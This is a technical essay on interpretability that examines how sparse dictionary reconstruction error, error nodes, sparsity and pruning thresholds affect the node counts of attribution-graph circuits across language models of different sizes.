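Error falls slowly as a dictionary gets wider. Halving the removable part of the error takes about 70 times as many features at *k* = 32, and about 23 times as many at *k* = 128. For a dictionary with a million features, raising *k*, the number of features active per token, from 32 to 128 lowers the error by 8 percentage points, while making the dictionary 16 times wider lowers it by 6. But the higher *k* also produces four times as many feature nodes before pruning.

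Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can barely compress. To see how noise would behave, they trained dictionaries on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the resulting exponents for width as roughly −0.04 for the noise and −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 Small. Doubling the width would therefore remove about 3% of the width-dependent error on noise and 16% on real activations. This makes noise a plausible explanation for the floor. However, the floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths tested, and a different kind of dictionary might get below it.

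### Larger models at the same sparsity

The team also trained dictionaries for a series of smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With *k* held at 32, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse for larger models, so the same increase in width reduced their error less.

A small difference in the exponent can greatly change how many features are needed to reduce the error. As a hypothetical example, suppose that error falls with the number of features $n$ as $n^{-0.20}$ for a small model and $n^{-0.15}$ for a large one. Halving the error would then take 32 times as many features for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one.

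The trend has several possible causes. A more capable model probably represents more concepts, including many rare ones, and dictionaries tend to learn frequent concepts first. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so 32 active features cover a smaller fraction of the available directions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations or show how much of the gap would close with more active features per token in the larger models.

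Wider dictionaries also take longer to train. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so a dictionary 32 times as wide would need nearly ten times as many tokens. Some of the added features may also be dead, meaning that they never fire. Anthropic's widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues found ways to limit dead features to 7% of their widest dictionary, which had 16 million features. Even so, the extra training gives researchers a practical reason to accept a higher error for a larger model.

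### What a wider dictionary would still miss

Better training might eventually remove the floor if it consists of features that no dictionary has learned yet, but some error will remain in every circuit if it consists of something that sparse features cannot represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using open dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

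They subtracted each reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the true activation *x* to get an error vector. They then looked for the linear map *B* that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}$$

A feature missing from the dictionary contributes mostly to the linear part of the error. If the model represents a concept along some direction and the dictionary has no feature for it, the error contains that direction at about the strength it has in *x*, so a linear map can recover it from *x*. Mistakes by the dictionary's encoder, such as leaving a feature inactive when it should fire, are harder to predict with a linear map and tend to end up in the nonlinear part, though some may be linearly predictable.

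The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, and it explained less for wider dictionaries. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error made up roughly the same share of the activations' variance at every width tested when L0 was held fixed. Wider dictionaries therefore reduced the error almost entirely by shrinking its linear part.

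For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total FVU as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

This gives 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 features, 22% for one with a million, and 18.6% as the width grows without limit. If the trends continue well beyond the tested widths, the nonlinear part would stay the same as the dictionary widens, and the linear part would keep shrinking as the dictionary learns missing features. The linear part would not disappear, because the fitted floor of 18.6% is higher than the estimated nonlinear part.

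Further experiments gave some support to the distinction. New dictionaries left 54% of the linear part's variance unexplained and 59% of the nonlinear part's, a fairly small difference, and the features they learned from the nonlinear part were less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size. A more thorough search for the right combination of active features reduced the nonlinear part only slightly, while using the outputs of dictionaries from earlier parts of the model reduced it more.

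Engels and colleagues also found that wide dictionaries mostly have trouble reconstructing the same tokens as narrow ones. A prompt that a narrow dictionary explains badly is therefore likely to remain one of the harder prompts for a wide dictionary. On short prompts, the average FVU they report may instead overstate the error. They excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because earlier work had found that tokens near the start are easier to reconstruct, but circuit studies often use prompts of only 10 or 20 tokens.

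Their experiments vary width and L0 within each model and don't establish whether the nonlinear part grows with model size. If it does, widening the larger model's dictionary may never bring its error down to the smaller model's level at the same L0. The larger model would then need more active features to match it, which would add nodes to its graphs.

### The 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

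The two largest dictionaries of Ameisen and colleagues seem to show the same trend. Error rises from about 11.5% for the 18-layer model to 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's dictionary has 30 million features, compared with 10 million, and an L0 of 235, compared with 88. On a ten-token prompt, Haiku's graph would start with about 2,350 feature nodes, compared with 880 for the 18-layer model, and would still leave more unexplained.

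The comparison can't isolate the effect of model size, because the model, width, L0 and error all differ. Haiku's dictionary has the larger width and L0, but these are totals over all layers, so its higher error need not come from the model. The small model's transcoder has 17 layers, with an average of about 590,000 features and 5 active features per layer. If Haiku had three times as many layers, its dictionary would have about the same width per layer and slightly fewer active features per layer.

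Haiku's 21.7% error also depends on the dictionary used. As the researchers trained wider dictionaries, both error and L0 fell for Haiku, while for the 18-layer model error fell and L0 stayed roughly constant. They also trained the wider dictionaries for more steps, so the improvement reflects both changes. A dictionary for Haiku with more than 30 million features might have had even lower error, and the gap between the models might have been smaller.

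### Model families with a common recipe

Model families whose dictionaries share a training method should allow better comparisons. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. They used the same learning rate, batch size and choice of widths for every model size. Their sparsity penalty grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target, and the targets for single-layer dictionaries were also the same for every model size.

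The second set is the Qwen3 transcoders described earlier, which have the same width for every model size. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured four transcoders from each family, two thirds of the way through the model. All four Gemma transcoders have about 262,000 features at that depth.

| Model | Expansion ratio | Features that ever fired | L0 in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 228 | 74% | 45 |
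| Gemma 3 4B | 102 | 67% | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68 | 63% | 47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 74% | 41 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 80 | 85% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64 | 93% | 35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40 | 95% | 44 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32 | 99% | 56 |

L0 hardly changes with model size in Gemma but almost triples in Qwen3. It stays flat in Gemma because the training penalty keeps it near its target, so a model that is harder to reconstruct will have higher error instead of higher L0. With an ordinary sparsity penalty, a harder model can also have more active features. The same difference between two models could therefore appear mainly as higher error under one method and mainly as more nodes under another.

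The Qwen3 dictionaries also use nearly all their features in the largest model, which suggests that this model could benefit from a wider dictionary. In Gemma, the share of features that ever fired falls from 1B to 12B and then rises at 27B, so it shows no consistent trend with model size.

These results provide more information about L0 than about error. McDougall and colleagues plot the trade-off between L0 and error for the 1B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski plot error for each model they studied, but to compare transcoders with neurons, not to estimate how error changes with model size. Any such trend in Qwen3 would also be hard to interpret, because the larger models have more active features, which should lower their error.

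Other published figures don't rise steadily with size. Cross-layer transcoders trained with the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) had an FVU of roughly 20% to 30% on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B described earlier had an FVU of 27%, within the same range, though the model is several times larger than Llama-3.2-1B. The error for Anthropic's 18-layer model was lower than any of these, and the error for Haiku was at the low end of the range.

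Model size alone is a poor guide to how much a particular dictionary will leave unexplained. At fixed sparsity, larger models in the GPT-4 family were harder to reconstruct, which is good evidence that size matters. But a dictionary's error also depends on how many features it has, how many can fire at once and how long it was trained.

### Why equal FVU can mean unequal damage

Even if dictionaries for two models have the same FVU, one might preserve its model's behaviour much better than the other. FVU gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and these aren't always the ones that matter most for the output.

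Shi and colleagues describe two cases in which variance did not reflect effect on a model's output. At one point in a model, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first token, yet an ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent it. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. In the other case, researchers at Anthropic isolated a component that accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance in the model's representations of concepts. When they replaced it with the same component from a different concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the representation instead. A dictionary could miss this small component and still have a low FVU.

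The effect of replacing activations with a dictionary's reconstruction also depends on where the dictionary is placed. McDougall and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The FVU was roughly similar at all three, but replacing the residual stream harmed the model's predictions most. This makes sense because the residual stream carries the accumulated output of all earlier layers, whereas one MLP adds only its own output.

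Differences in architecture can have a similar effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how far a model's next-token probabilities shifted when transcoders replaced its MLPs. At a similar L0, the shift was larger for Gemma 3 than for Llama and Qwen3. They link this to an extra step in Gemma 3 that rescales each MLP's output. They found that a model using only its most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, matched the original predictions better than transcoders did, despite a higher FVU.

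Gao and colleagues proposed a more tangible measure of damage, the compute needed to train a language model that performs as well as the damaged one. When they replaced one layer's residual stream in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the harm from the replacement with the harm from setting the activations to zero. Even a poor dictionary scores well on that measure because zeroing the activations does so much harm.

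Measured in compute, the same increase in loss is also more serious for a stronger model. Loss falls more slowly as training compute increases, so a strong model needs a lot of extra compute for a small improvement. An error that adds the same amount to the loss of two models therefore undoes a larger share of the stronger model's training.

FVU is still useful for comparing similar dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and changed only the width, lower reconstruction error reliably came with less damage to the model's predictions. This gives some reason to trust FVU when comparing dictionaries of different widths for one layer of one model, but much less reason to treat an FVU of 20% in one model as equivalent to 20% in another.

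### How error builds up through the layers

FVU measures each layer's error on inputs from the original model. Once dictionaries replace all the MLPs, later layers receive distorted inputs unlike those used to train the dictionaries, so the dictionaries' errors can grow. This helps explain why the 18-layer model's replacement missed half of the test tokens despite its low average error. The test was also demanding because Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

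Even the corrected replacement stops matching the original once researchers change its features. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the strength of the effects. Larger dictionaries did worse on this test despite their lower FVU.

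Error builds up in a similar way in the attribution graph. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each node comes from something other than replacement error, giving more weight to influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it measures how much of the influence from the input tokens to the output travels only through features. A path of several steps counts in full only if no step involves error.

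As a rough approximation, the replacement score should equal the completeness score raised to the power of the average path length. Ameisen and colleagues give examples that allow a check:

| Dictionary for the 18-layer model | Completeness score | Average path length | Estimated replacement score | Reported replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
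| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The path lengths and the scores come from different example prompts, so the close match may be partly luck. It still shows how two dictionaries can explain individual steps almost equally well but differ greatly in how much of a whole path they explain. At a completeness score of 0.80, a five-step path would retain only about a third of its influence.

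Larger models usually have more layers, so their graphs can contain longer paths. If the paths are longer, a larger model's graph will have a lower replacement score even when its dictionary explains each step equally well. Cross-layer transcoders reduce this problem by shortening the paths. *CLT-Forge* reports replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, well above the 0.61 for Anthropic's 18-layer model, even though its dictionaries have a higher reconstruction error. The prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is another reason not to judge a graph's quality by FVU alone.

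## How unexplained activity changes the node count

Activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce appears in an attribution graph as error nodes. A dictionary that leaves more activity unexplained can produce a smaller pruned circuit than a better one, because a few large error nodes take the place of many features. It can also produce a larger circuit if it approximates a missing feature with several loosely related ones.

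### Error nodes

Error nodes correct each MLP's output before it reaches the next layer, so the local replacement model matches the original model on the prompt it was built for, however poor the dictionary is. If no features fired, the error nodes would carry almost the whole output of every MLP. The prediction would still be exact, but the graph would contain only tokens, error nodes and outputs, and would explain very little.

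The MLP computes the missing activity from its input, but the dictionary doesn't capture that computation. An error node therefore has no incoming edges, so any path traced back from the output ends there. Ameisen and colleagues describe how this can break a chain of similar features that amplify each other. If the dictionary lacks one feature in the chain, tracing can miss the earlier ones.

An error's position matters as well as its size, because an error node near the output can hide a long series of steps, while one in the first layer has little before it to hide. Each error node also counts as one node, no matter how many concepts the dictionary missed at that point. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) also include error nodes in their graphs, but consider them too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons.

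### Adding up influence

To decide which nodes matter for the output, Ameisen and colleagues count effects that pass through other nodes as well as direct ones. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|a_s w_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |a_{s'} w_{s' \to t}|}.$$

From here on, *A* stands for these shares and not for the raw edges. The entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node *t*'s input that comes directly from node *s*. To get the share that arrives through one intermediate node *u*, multiply the two shares along the path and add up over every possible *u*. The result, $\sum_u A_{tu}A_{us}$, is the corresponding entry of $A^2$. Paths with three edges give $A^3$, and so on. The total over all paths is

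$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Multiplying this series by *A* removes its first term, so $AB = B - A$. Rearranging gives $(I - A)B = A$, where *I* is the identity matrix, and therefore

$$B = (I - A)^{-1}A = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series has finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. (*SCAN*, a 2026 method for editing a model's knowledge, similarly builds its total attribution from two-step and three-step paths.) A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of *B*. If the graph includes several candidate outputs, the method averages their rows, weighted by probability.

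As a made-up example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% from a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" feature gets all its input from the token "Dallas". The "say Austin" feature gets half its input from "Texas" and half from an error node.

| Node | Direct share | Share through other nodes | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" feature | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
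| "Texas" feature | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Error node | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Dallas" token | 0 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

Because influence is calculated from absolute values, it counts nodes that lower a feature's input as well as nodes that raise it. If one node raises the input by 5 and another lowers it by 4, they receive shares of 56% and 44%, although the net effect is an increase of 1. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give the first node 100%. The choice between these methods can change both the scores and the circuit.

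To check whether influence predicts what happens in the real model, they also switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence predicted the change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, and much better than its activation strength. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72. This is fairly good support for using influence to rank features. The tests don't cover error nodes, so nobody knows whether the influence of error nodes is estimated as accurately.

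### The replacement and completeness scores

Tokens and error nodes are the only nodes without inputs. Every other node's input shares add up to 1, so if one follows the output's input back far enough, all of it ends at either a token or an error node. Writing $b_s$ for the influence of node *s*, the replacement score is therefore

$$R = \sum_{s\, \in\, \text{tokens}} b_s = 1 - \sum_{s\, \in\, \text{errors}} b_s.$$

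In the "Austin" example it is 0.7. The completeness score, written out for every feature and output *t*, is

$$C = \frac{\sum_t b_t \left(1 - \sum_{s\, \in\, \text{errors}} A_{ts}\right)}{\sum_t b_t}.$$

The output node has no influence on itself, so its probability serves as its weight. If "Austin" is the only candidate output, that weight is 1. The output and the "Texas" feature have no error in their inputs, while half of the input to "say Austin" is error. The completeness score is therefore (1 + 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.7 + 0.6), or 0.87. A single error node makes the two scores differ by 17 points.

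Other work uses the same names for different quantities. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has versions of both scores that credit only features a user has grouped, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). A low score there may mean the user left many features ungrouped, even if the dictionary is good. Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for a test of how well the model performs without the circuit.

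### How pruning treats error nodes

The pruning code that Ameisen and colleagues published ranks error nodes in the same list as all other nodes, so it removes those with little influence and keeps those with a lot, which count toward the 80%. One of their heavily pruned graphs has only 27 nodes, although its prompt is long enough to give the 18-layer model more than a hundred error nodes. Unless the count leaves error nodes out, pruning must have removed most of them.

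Hanna and colleagues use the same algorithm in circuit-tracer. Its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists error nodes as sources of influence alongside features and tokens. The code from Ameisen and colleagues stops adding nodes just before the running total passes the threshold, while Hanna and Ameisen describe a rule that includes the node that brings the total to the threshold. The two versions can therefore differ by one node.

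Pruning can hide a large error. In the "Austin" example, the four influences add up to 2.3, more than 1 because the same input is counted again at each step of a path. The token and the two features account for 2.0, or 87%, of this total. Hanna and Ameisen's version of the rule prunes the error node, leaving a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", even though 30% of the output's input originally came from that node. Recomputing the scores after pruning can still reveal this, because Ameisen and colleagues then count everything that pruning removed as error.

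The number of nodes the rule keeps also depends on how evenly influence is spread. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied an 80% rule to graphs for the image generator FLUX.1, which processes image and text in separate streams. The pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for targets in the image stream and 493 for targets in the text stream. The paper attributes this difference to a few features holding most of the influence in the image stream, so the running total reaches 80% sooner. A large error node concentrates influence in a similar way, but the cause is activity that the dictionary doesn't explain.

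### How a worse dictionary can give a smaller circuit

Suppose ten equally strong causes determine a model's output. One dictionary has features for nine of them, and an error node supplies the remaining 10% of the input to the output. A worse dictionary has features for only six, so its error node supplies 40%. For simplicity, this example leaves the input tokens out of the ranking.

With the better dictionary, all ten nodes have an influence of 10%, so an 80% rule keeps eight of them, at least seven of which are features. With the worse dictionary, the error node ranks first with 40%, and four features supply the other 40% needed to reach 80%, so the circuit has five nodes. The model and its computation are the same in both cases, but the dictionary that explains less gives a circuit with about half as many features.

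The difference in total nodes depends on where the missing causes are. If they are in four different layers or tokens, they produce four error nodes with 10% each. The 80% rule then keeps eight nodes, the same total as for the better dictionary, but only four to six of them are features. A total that includes error nodes can therefore stay the same while the explained part of the circuit shrinks.

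This problem wouldn't arise if features alone had to supply 80% of the influence. The better dictionary would need eight features, and the worse one couldn't reach the threshold because its features supply only 60%. A researcher would have to report that the worse dictionary was inadequate for this prompt, instead of publishing a small circuit.

A low node count may mislead even when researchers are not measuring complexity. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trained a classifier on properties of pruned graphs to detect mistakes in a model's reasoning. The paper suggests that a sparse graph with few connections may indicate a failed computation. A graph might also be sparse because the dictionary handled the text badly. The classifier can partly account for this because its inputs include separate counts of the features and error nodes left after pruning,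 and the total influence of the error nodes.

### When missing features add nodes

When a dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, it may activate several related features whose decoder vectors add up to roughly the right direction, so the error node doesn't have to account for the whole concept. Ameisen and colleagues found a mixture of features active on Michael Jordan's name when the 18-layer model completed a sentence about his sport. One responds to the full name and others to "Michael", to other celebrities, or to Jordan along with unrelated things. One of these fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers grouped them all into one supernode. A dictionary without a suitable Jordan feature could produce a mixture like this, but the case doesn't prove that the feature is missing, since the model may use several signals for the name.

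In the ten-cause example, suppose the worse dictionary approximates each of its four missing causes with three other features. Each of these twelve features has an influence of 2.5%, and each missing cause leaves another 2.5% as error. The error node's influence is now 10%, the same as for the better dictionary. To reach 80%, the pruning rule must keep the six original features, the error node and four of the small features, for a total of eleven nodes.

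The results also depend on the pruning rule:

| Pruning rule | Nine causes captured | Six captured, four left as error | Six captured, four approximated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank features and error nodes together, keep 80% of influence | 8 nodes | 5 nodes | 11 nodes |
| Rank features only, keep 80% of the features' influence | 8 features | 5 features | 11 features |
| Features alone must supply 80% of all influence | 8 features | Impossible | 14 features |
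| Keep every node with an influence of at least 5% | 10 nodes | 7 nodes | 7 nodes |

The last rule resembles the one used by Marks and colleagues, who keep any feature or error node whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold. Because the threshold applies to each node separately, a large error node can't cause features to be dropped. But the rule still drops all twelve small features, which together account for 30% of the influence. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* makes a related criticism, that scoring nodes one at a time overlooks their collective behaviour.

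Replacement error can raise or lower the node count, so researchers can't correct the count by assuming one direction. The direction depends on whether the dictionary leaves a missing concept to the error node or approximates it with other features, and on how the pruning rule treats the error node and those features. Knowing the size of the error isn't enough either. In the table, two dictionaries both leave 10% to the error node, but the usual 80% rule keeps eight nodes for the one that captures nine causes and eleven for the one that approximates four.

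In comparisons across model sizes, a higher replacement error in the larger model could hide extra complexity or create the appearance of it, and so could a dictionary that is better than the smaller model's.

### How much error nodes matter in real graphs

In the worst cases, error nodes make up most of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request, written with scrambled letters and mixed capitalization, for an office macro that would search for passwords. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active just before its answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

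The model must have recognised the scrambled request well enough to refuse it, but a count of features alone would suggest that it did very little with the words. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the text is very unlike typical prompts, so a poor reconstruction isn't surprising. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that error nodes often carry a considerable share of the influence, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts. If so, feature counts may be least reliable on the most demanding tasks.

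Marks and colleagues found more direct evidence that models depend on activity their dictionaries don't capture. They built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2 2B, using sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They repeated the test with error nodes removed from the circuit. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well even a large circuit could perform. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

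This fits the results for the Gemma 3 dictionaries, where replacing the residual stream also did the most harm. The transcoder graphs described above contain only MLP errors, which are more like the less harmful errors. The experiment doesn't show what information the errors carried. Removing them gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which may disrupt the model even if the errors have little to do with grammar.

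In the same experiment, removing only a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error nodes left in place, so the error nodes alone were not sufficient for the task. For these models, a good explanation seems to need both the features and at least some of the activity the dictionaries don't capture.

Wider dictionaries leave less activity unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on the 18-layer model and measured replacement and completeness scores, before pruning, on 260 short texts. Both scores improved a lot with width, but with diminishing returns. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than adding features did.

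This improvement means that width can change the node count even without feature splitting. As a dictionary gets wider, features take over influence that error nodes had before, so reaching 80% may require more features. In the ten-cause example, capturing nine causes instead of six raises the number of features kept from four to seven or eight, although no feature has split. When a wider dictionary produces a larger circuit, the cause may therefore be finer features, better coverage, or both. The replacement score can help tell these apart, since splitting a feature without improving the reconstruction would leave the score about the same.

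### Why matching outputs don't show matching mechanisms

The error nodes guarantee a perfect match on the original prompt, so the match can't be evidence that the graph describes the model's mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Comparing mechanisms requires changing something inside both models and checking whether they respond the same way.

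A node count can be wrong even when the replacement error is zero, because a dictionary with no error on its training data may still have learned the wrong mechanism. Suppose an MLP adds two signals, *x* and *y*, that are always equal in the training data. A feature that reads only *x* and writes it at double strength reproduces the output exactly, since 2*x* = *x* + *y* whenever *x* = *y*, and both scores can be perfect. But the graph would show one cause, while the model uses two. Changing *y* alone would change the model's output but not the feature's.

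Changing features in an experiment tests a circuit better than checking its output does, but some of the results are nearly guaranteed. If a graph has an edge from feature *P* to feature *Q*, suppressing *P* will almost always lower *Q*, because the edge and the experiment use the same fixed weights and frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard the later effects as the real test. If *Q* activates another feature that promotes the output, that feature and the output should also change as the graph predicts.

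In the researchers' case studies, the predicted effects usually appeared, but often only after a stronger change than the graph would suggest. Setting a feature to zero frequently did not change the model's prediction, so they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of a single feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output, while a change five times as strong had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that such features play the expected roles but capture only part of the mechanism. The rest may lie in error nodes, or in other features that do the same job but that pruning has removed from the count.

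## How sparsity, dictionary type and pruning change the node count

For the same prompt, model and dictionary, changing the pruning threshold can change a circuit's node count almost ninefold. The type of dictionary and its sparsity also have large effects on the count. The size of these effects helps in judging differences between models. For example, if a larger model's circuit has twice as many nodes, but a small change in the pruning threshold would also double the count, the difference is weak evidence about the models.

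### Pruning thresholds

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds. The threshold is the share of total influence that the remaining nodes account for. In the completeness scores below, everything that pruning removed counts as error.

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Relative to the default | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
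| 0.95 | 236 | 4.3 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

Raising the pruning threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies the node count by 2.5, a change nearly as large as the 2.7-fold difference in unpruned feature nodes between the dictionaries for the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues call their default threshold arbitrary. They chose it by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

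The node count is so sensitive to the threshold because many nodes each have a little influence. If all nodes had equal influence, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 would increase the count by only 19%, but here the count more than quadruples. Moving from the smallest circuit to the next adds 28 nodes and raises completeness by 0.12. Moving from the second-largest circuit to the largest adds 99 nodes but raises completeness by only 0.04, about a tenth as much per node.

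Changing the pruning threshold can even change which of two circuits is larger. Suppose that in one graph, 10 nodes have 8% of the influence each and 200 minor nodes share the remaining 20% equally. Another graph has 40 nodes with 2.5% each. At a threshold of 0.8, the first graph keeps 10 nodes and the second keeps 32. At 0.95, the first keeps 160 and the second keeps 38. Two people comparing the same small and large models could therefore get opposite results if they each used a different threshold. Reporting counts at several thresholds would reveal this.

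### Fixed numbers, fractions and shares

Some methods prune by share of influence, while others keep a fixed number of nodes or a fixed fraction of the candidates. Li and Subramani, for example, kept the top 10% of scored features on each prompt.

To see how a wider dictionary affects the results of these rules, suppose a narrow dictionary gives 1,000 active feature nodes on a prompt, and the top 100 account for 80% of the influence. A wider dictionary might add another 1,000 active features that have almost no influence. Or it might replace every feature with two that fire together and each have half its influence.

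| Rule | Narrow dictionary | 1,000 negligible features added | Every feature replaced by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 100 nodes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the top 10% of active features | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Keep 80% of the influence | 100 | About 100 | 200 |

When the researcher fixes the number of nodes in advance, the count is useless for comparing models, but how much those nodes explain can still vary. In the last column, for example, the top 100 nodes cover only 50 of the original features.

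Pruning that keeps a fixed fraction of candidates makes the node count proportional to the number of candidates. If the candidates are all the features in the dictionary, doubling the width doubles the node count, regardless of what the model computes. If they are only the active features, the count depends on L0 and prompt length, so width matters only when it changes L0. In the table, increasing the width doubles L0, which could not happen in a TopK dictionary with a fixed *k*.

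A pruning rule that keeps a fixed share of influence does not itself depend on dictionary width. Extra features with negligible influence barely change the node count, which is a good reason to prefer this rule. The count can still change when features split or when a wider dictionary takes over influence from error nodes. Marks and colleagues instead kept nodes whose effect exceeded a minimum. That rule also ignores negligible features, but splitting a feature can push both halves below the cut-off and shrink the circuit.

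### Limits on the number of nodes traced

Methods that prune by influence can also have a fixed limit on the number of nodes. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph in stages. They start from the output, repeatedly trace the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and stop at a target number of nodes. They count untraced nodes as error.

Hanna and colleagues included a similar option in circuit-tracer. According to its package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the software keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes by default, the same cap used in the Qwen3 planning study. The usual 80% pruning rule then applies to what remains.

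The same limit of 7,500 features can affect two models differently. In the Qwen3 transcoders described earlier, L0 was 19 in one layer of the 1.7B model and 56 in one layer of the 14B model. If the other layers were similar, the smaller model's 28 layers would have 532 active features per token and the larger model's 40 layers would have 2,240. The smaller model would reach the limit at the 15th token and the larger one at the fourth. On a 20-token prompt, the limit would equal about 70% of the smaller model's candidate features and 17% of the larger model's.

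The features left out should be the least influential, so the pruned circuits may not lose much. But the acronym graph shows that minor nodes can make up much of the node count, and a limit removes those first. The limit would have the greatest effect on the count at high thresholds.

### Learned masks

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes a method that chooses nodes by training a mask, a set of on-off switches for the features, instead of ranking them. Features can be partly on at first, but training gradually forces each one fully on or off. Features that are off take their average value for that token position. The training objective is to match the full model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one while using few features. The sparsity multiplier sets the penalty for each extra feature and therefore determines how large the circuit will be.

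One circuit found in this way retained 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. The researchers also tried the approach of Marks and colleagues, which estimates each feature's effect separately and selects features by applying a threshold. On every task they reported, the mask recovered more performance than this method for a given number of features. The gap was small for subject-verb agreement but large for predicting what a program prints when it looks up a name in a Python dictionary. On that task, the threshold method recovered less than half of the model's performance.

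With the same model, dictionaries and task, the number of features needed to reach a target can depend heavily on the search method, so a smaller circuit may only reflect a better search. The masks do seem to find a stable core of features. Across ten masks trained with different sparsity multipliers, the features in the smaller circuits nearly always appeared in the larger ones too. This is encouraging for identifying important features, but it doesn't show that any of the ten sizes is the right one.

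The figure of fewer than 20 also can't be compared with the 55 nodes of the acronym circuit. The Gemma study placed sparse autoencoders at only four points in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and left out error nodes. Its circuits therefore show which information is present at those four depths, not where the model computed it. Information that passes through the whole model unchanged needs a feature at every point, so the circuits for indirect object identification were large, because each name had to appear in all four dictionaries. Using eight dictionaries would roughly double that part of the count.

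### Why per-layer graphs are longer

The problem is worse with per-layer transcoders, because they give the model a new set of features at every layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which asks for Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the whole path collapsed into features in layer 1.

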